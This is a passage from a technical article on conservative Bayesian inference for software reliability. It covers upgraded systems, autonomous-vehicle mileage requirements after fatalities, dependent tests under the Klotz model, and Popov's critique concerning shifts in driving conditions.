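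Failure-free tests of the new system quickly lower this bound, as they do for a single system. It falls to 0.0051 after ten failure-free demands and to 0.00104 after 1,000. An assessor who is certain of the improvement starts at 0.011 and reaches 0.00135 after ten demands. The difference between partial confidence and certainty is therefore large at first but almost disappears after 1,000 demands.

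The bound cannot fall below 0.001 in either case, because the new system may be no better than the old one, which may itself be no better than its bound.

A belief that the old system may be perfect can remove this floor. If the old system is perfect with probability 0.5, and the new system is no worse with probability 0.9, then the new system is perfect with probability at least 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the bound is 0.000037 and still falling. If the doubt about the improvement were 0.5 or more, matching or exceeding the probability that the old system is perfect, the assessor could not guarantee that the new system has any chance of being perfect, and the floor would remain.

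### Why the old system's distribution is not a cautious prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the distribution for the old system's pfd as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this is optimistic once tests begin, although it looks cautious because it assumes no improvement.

In one example, the old system's pfd has a Beta distribution with a mean of about 0.001. If the assessor uses this distribution as the prior for the new system, 100,000 failure-free demands reduce the probability of failure on the next demand to 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The guaranteed figure is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high. In the worst case, the new system has the same pfd as the old one up to a threshold of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and a pfd equal to that threshold wherever the old pfd is higher. The new system is better above the threshold, but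 the improvement replaces very bad pfds, which the tests would have exposed, with moderately bad ones that are more likely to go undetected.

If the assessor is only 90% confident of the improvement, the guaranteed figure rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and can never fall below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. The old system has a 10% chance of being better than that lower limit, and the worst-case prior assigns all of the assessor's 10% doubt to those cases, so the new system is worse than the old one in exactly those cases.

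Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on such a belief. They suggested that experience with fixing faults justifies a confidence of at least 0.5, because programmers succeed more often than they make matters worse. Adding an independent safety check to an existing system would justify much higher confidence.

### Adding the old system's own record

The 2020 results use tests of the new system only, and the old system's history enters through the assessor's beliefs. Salako and colleagues included the number of failure-free demands on both systems. They also changed the goal to confidence in a bound. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that each system has a pfd of 10⁻¹⁰ or better, and wants 95% confidence that the new one is at 10⁻⁸ or better. Without any record of the old system, this takes 75.5 million failure-free demands on the new one. Their formulas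 give the following requirements once the old system has a record:

| Failure-free demands on the old system | Demands needed on the new system, 95% confidence in improvement | Demands needed on the new system, 80% confidence in improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million | 87 million |
| 100 million | 44 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |

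At 95% confidence, a good record can reduce the testing needed by more than three quarters, but a much longer one means more testing than having no record. The worst-case prior includes a 5% probability that the old system is almost perfect while the new one has a pfd just above 10⁻⁸. A moderate record helps the claim because it counts mainly against the possibility that both systems are inadequate. A very long record favours an almost perfect old system even over one with a pfd of 10⁻¹⁰, and so favours the pairing in which the new system is inadequate. The testing needed also rises at the first demand, because the prior pairs an old system that always fails with a good new one, and a single success of the old system eliminates that pair.

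If the assessor is 80% confident that the new system improves on the old one, the old record never helps. The assessor gives a 10% probability to the new system missing its goal of 10⁻¹⁰. Because this is smaller than the 20% doubt about the improvement, the worst-case prior can pair every inadequate new system with an almost perfect old one. The result is the same for any confidence in improvement between 10% and 90%. The old record helps only when the assessor is more confident of the improvement than of the new system meeting its goal.

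Hardly anyone would believe that an excellent old system makes an inadequate successor more likely. Salako and colleagues agree, and they advise an assessor who meets such a prior to look for justified beliefs that would exclude it. They examine two stronger forms of belief:

- The new system is no worse and the old system's pfd is also below a stated bound.
- The new system is equally likely to be no worse whether the old one meets its goal, narrowly misses it or is much worse. An added safety monitor might justify this, because it should help however good the original system was.

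With 75.5 million failure-free demands on the old system and 95% for each belief, both forms give more confidence than the simple belief in improvement, and the first gives the most. The three sound similar when stated informally. Salako and colleagues warn assessors to choose the form that their evidence supports, not the one that gives the best result.

### One system in two environments

The same mathematics covers a single system that moves to a new environment, if the assessor believes the new environment is no harsher. Littlewood and colleagues mention a case in which this belief was wrong. Engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, whose first flight failed in 1996.

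*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a self-driving vehicle that has operated in a city in winter and will operate there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, and the paper uses this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. It reports that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

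But their confidence figures seem too high. They report 84.4% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻³ after 200 summer scenarios and no winter record. Their assessor starts with 80% confidence in 10⁻⁴, and the formula for a single system then guarantees only 82.7%. The belief about winter and summer cannot raise that guarantee without a winter record.

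## Autonomous vehicles, dependent tests and machine learning

Self-driving vehicles are a harder case for CBI than the protection software it was first meant for. Earlier CBI papers covered only failure-free records, because a nuclear protection system that fails in testing goes back to its developers. Vehicles that rely on machine learning do crash, and a test car had already killed someone in Arizona by 2019. That year, Zhao, Valentin Robu, David Flynn, Kizito Salako and Lorenzo Strigini published a paper extending CBI to records that include failures, followed by a longer version in 2020.

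### Miles needed without a fatality

They measure safety by the probability of failure per mile (pfm), here the chance of a fatality on a randomly chosen mile. For American drivers in 2013 it was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about one fatality in 92 million miles. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used classical inference to calculate that a self-driving vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as those drivers.

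An assessor who uses CBI states two beliefs before the road tests:

- The assessor has confidence c that the pfm is no worse than a goal ε. In the main example ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than human drivers.
- The assessor is certain that the pfm is no better than some lower limit, such as 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

If there are no fatalities, the lower limit has no effect, and the two-point calculation explained earlier gives the required mileage. With c = 0.9, the vehicle needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, and with c = 0.1 it needs 476 million.

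Even 69 million miles is far more than the little over 20 million autonomous miles that Waymo's whole fleet had driven on public roads when the 2020 paper appeared. The method is more practical for modest targets, such as those for farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas. With the first worked example's goal of 10⁻⁴ and claim of 10⁻³, 95% confidence requires about 830 failure-free miles.

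### After a fatality

With f failures in n miles, the guaranteed confidence in a claimed bound p becomes

c·x₁ᶠ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᶠ / [c·x₁ᶠ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᶠ + (1 − c)·x₂ᶠ(1 − x₂)ⁿ⁻ᶠ]

where x₁ is the point that holds the probability in favour of the claim and x₂ the point that holds the rest. A fatality changes where the worst-case prior puts them. The chance of the observed record, xᶠ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᶠ, now peaks at the observed rate f/n and falls away on both sides.

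The worst-case prior puts x₁ where it makes the record least likely, which is at one end of the range between the lower limit and ε. After one fatality and any realistic mileage, that end is the lower limit, since a vehicle with a pfm of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost never have killed anyone. In the example, x₁ returns to ε only after 106 billion miles. The other point, x₂, stays just above p unless the observed rate, f/n, is higher than p. It then moves to f/n, the value that makes the record most likely.

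A single fatality therefore raises the mileage needed to support the claim from 69 million to about 1.56 billion. The table compares CBI, with c = 0.9, with Bayesian inference from a uniform prior. The first, third and fourth rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and the second applies the same formulas to the original claim.

| Claimed bound on the pfm | Fatalities | Miles needed, uniform prior | Miles needed, CBI |
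|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 435 million | 1.56 billion |
| 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The 2019 paper also lists classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles for the last two rows. Those figures match a test of whether the vehicle beats the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which is an easier claim than the ones in the table, so comparing them with the CBI figures exaggerates how demanding CBI is.

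Suppose a company has just reached 69 million miles without a fatality when its vehicle kills someone. It finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and asks the regulator to let it continue testing. To restore its claim, it must drive about 1.5 billion more miles without a fatality. For a company with an extremely long record, the extra distance required levels off at 1/ε, or about 9.2 billion miles, whatever confidence it started with.

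Zhao and colleagues defend these numbers as necessary to avoid hidden optimism. Much of the mileage is needed because the assessor has specified so little. Each tenfold reduction in the lower limit adds about 210 million miles to the 1.56 billion, and with a limit of zero the guaranteed confidence after one fatality would be zero however far the vehicle drove. If the assessor could justify placing all of the 0.9 close to ε, about 500 million miles would be enough. The lower limit therefore needs careful support once a failure has occurred, although it is irrelevant when the record is clean. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from statistics on accidents that no control software could have prevented.

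### What supports the prior belief

The saving in the first row of the table requires 90% confidence, before any road testing, in a pfm of about one in nine billion. Engineers cannot get this confidence from the driving software itself by the usual method of checking the design against its requirements, because a neural network is trained rather than derived step by step from requirements.

Zhao and colleagues look instead to a separate safety subsystem that does something simple, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. If it uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could start from the share of similar subsystems, verified in the same way, that had no safety faults, then lower that figure to allow for doubtful data. Failure-free simulation would raise the figure, and automated testing and formal verification of the neural networks might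 raise it further.

The 2019 paper leaves open how to justify a belief strong enough for road vehicles, and the 2020 version still lists this as needing investigation. The 90% figure is an illustration, and no one had justified it for an actual vehicle.

The formula assumes a constant pfm, but companies keep retraining their vehicles during road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a good safety subsystem might also hold the overall pfm steady while the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, since retrained software makes different mistakes and the subsystem may not catch the new ones equally well.

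Companies have much more data on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as developers fix faults, to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. After correction for past bias, most of the models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts help a company plan its testing but are weak evidence of safety, because drivers sometimes take over needlessly, sometimes miss a danger, and probably become less alert as the software improves. A company also cannot tell from the trend whether the latest update has made the vehicle worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the forecasts could be used to form prior beliefs, provided that someone first checks whether the models' 99% confidence statements come true 99% of the time.

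CBI has also been applied to robots and deep learning. In 2019 Zhao, Robu, Flynn and others used it in the runtime verification of robots sent into extreme environments, where a program checks a mathematical model of the robot against its requirements while the robot is working. CBI provided estimates for the parts of the model that concern catastrophic failure. Another application is in assurance cases for deep learning, which are structured arguments that the evidence supports a safety claim. In each application somebody still has to justify the prior belief, such as 90% confidence in a neural network, because the theorems only show what follows from it.

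### Tests that may not be independent

All these calculations treat each demand or mile as independent of the others. This is doubtful, because a vehicle caught in sudden bad weather may make several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor remain unsure about independence. They used a model that the statistician J. Klotz published in 1973, with two unknowns. One is the pfd, x, which is the same for every demand. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes come in clusters, and if it is smaller they tend to alternate. The chance of n successes in a row is

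(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

With λ = x, the probability of passing n tests reduces to the familiar (1 − x)ⁿ. With λ = 1, it is 1 − x for any n, because the system either fails every test or passes them all. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would then have about a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests. Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect, since further successes provide no information about the pfd if the test demands are all too easy or the oracle is missing the failures.

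In Salako and Zhao's main example, the assessor has a full prior for the pfd but gives a 5% probability to positive correlation (clustering) and 5% to negative correlation. The worst-case prior assigns the clustering to systems that miss the target. As successful tests accumulate, confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at first grows almost as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that confidence eventually declines with any doubt of this kind, however small. A good system with independent failures must fail sooner or later, so it becomes less likely to produce an unbroken run of successes as the run gets longer, while a bad system with λ = 1 is equally likely to produce a run of any length. Doubt about negative correlation makes no visible difference when all the tests succeed.

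In a follow-up, Salako and Zhao replaced the full prior with a single belief that the pfd meets a goal. In one of their examples, the goal is 10⁻⁵ and the system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident in a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ or better. If the assessor gives a probability of just 0.35% to positive correlation, the 99% bound becomes 0.1 or worse, at least 2,000 times weaker.

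If an assessor starts with 70% confidence in the goal, then in the worst case 100,000 successes shrink that 0.70 to a weight of about 0.26, while the 0.0035 of doubt hardly shrinks. The doubt then makes up more than 1% of the total weight, so the assessor cannot reach 99% confidence in any useful bound.

Some prior belief that the program is perfect limits the damage here too. An assessor who is 70% confident that the program is perfect, and assigns 5% probability to positive correlation, can approach about 93% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴. More testing cannot raise that limit, because a perfect program and a perfectly clustered one could produce the same test record.

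Oddly, a few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out λ = 1. A long enough run of later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty, though the number needed may be enormous. But if the failures were isolated and the assessor's belief in clustering was at least as strong as the belief in the goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many successes follow. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather stronger evidence before they start testing, including evidence that the test demands and the oracle are sound.

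In the Klotz model, each outcome depends only on the one before and the type of correlation never changes, so the model cannot represent a software update or a stormy season. Salako and Zhao suggest that an assessor who doubts the model should repeat the analysis with a slightly more general one.

### When driving conditions change

CBI also assumes that the tests represent use, so a vehicle must be tested in the same mix of roads, traffic and weather that it will meet in use. Popov (2025) objects in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that this assumption is hard to justify and even harder to enforce. A black-box model here counts all miles alike, whatever the conditions. Popov prefers a white-box model, as he does in his criticism of the two-channel models.

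Popov's contrived example has five driving conditions. The riskiest has an expected probability of failure per mile (pfm) of 0.0066, the others have between 0.0013 and 0.0025, and the assessor expects 10% of future miles to be of the riskiest kind. Five vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, with 127 of those miles in the riskiest condition. Popov's model also uses these miles to update the expected mix of future driving conditions, which raises the expected share of the riskiest condition to about 23%.

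The accident-free miles lower the expected pfm in every condition, but the overall expected pfm, calculated from Popov's inputs, rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245. The rise comes entirely from a change in the mix of conditions, which a black-box assessor doesn't see. With the original mix, the overall figure would have fallen to 0.00195.

Popov also compares his model with CBI and finds CBI less conservative. For the strictest claim, a pfm of 0.001 or better, confidence after the 500 miles is 0.023 in his model and 0.0283 under CBI. His CBI figures for two looser claims are wrong, however, and the table adds a recalculation from his own prior:

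| Claimed bound on the pfm | CBI, Popov's figure | CBI, recalculated | Full prior, conditions ignored | Full prior, five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 | 0.0537 | 0.023 |
| 0.002 | 0.5363 | 0.4121 | 0.5603 | 0.3607 |
| 0.003 | 0.9260 | 0.8214 | 0.9124 | 0.7633 |

In the last row, Popov's CBI figure is higher than the result from a full prior, which should be impossible. His prior gives a probability of 0.8214 to a pfm of 0.003 or better and only 0.0283 to a pfm of 0.001 or better, but the published 0.9260 results only if the whole 0.8214 is placed at 0.001. If it is placed at 0.003, the claim and the belief have the same bound, and failure-free miles leave the confidence at 0.8214. The middle row contains the same error.

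The recalculated figures must be below the full-prior results in every row, and they are, because when an assessor takes the stated beliefs from a full prior, that prior is one of those CBI considers, so the worst case cannot be better than it. The recalculated figures are also above the five-condition figures in every row. Popov's main objection still stands, because CBI is conservative about the prior but offers no protection if the mix of conditions shifts.

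Popov's remedy is to record mileage and accidents separately for each condition. A company that moves its vehicles to a new city could then reuse most of its record and do further testing only in conditions where it has little evidence. This requires a much larger prior, with a full distribution for each condition and another for the mix of conditions, which is the kind of detail CBI was designed to avoid. Popov also assumes that mileage in one condition provides no evidence about safety in another. He concedes that this may be difficult to defend, since a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions.

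Popov also doubts that CBI is useful in practice, because he finds it too sensitive to accidents. If two of the 500 miles include an accident, the guaranteed confidence in a pfm of 0.001 drops from 0.0283 to about 10⁻⁶. The drop has the same cause as the billion-mile penalties for a fatality. The worst-case prior puts the favourable probability at the lower limit, which he set at 10⁻⁵, and the rest at the observed rate of 0.004. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, the confidence would be about 100 times higher, and with all the favourable probability at 0.001, it would be 0.008.
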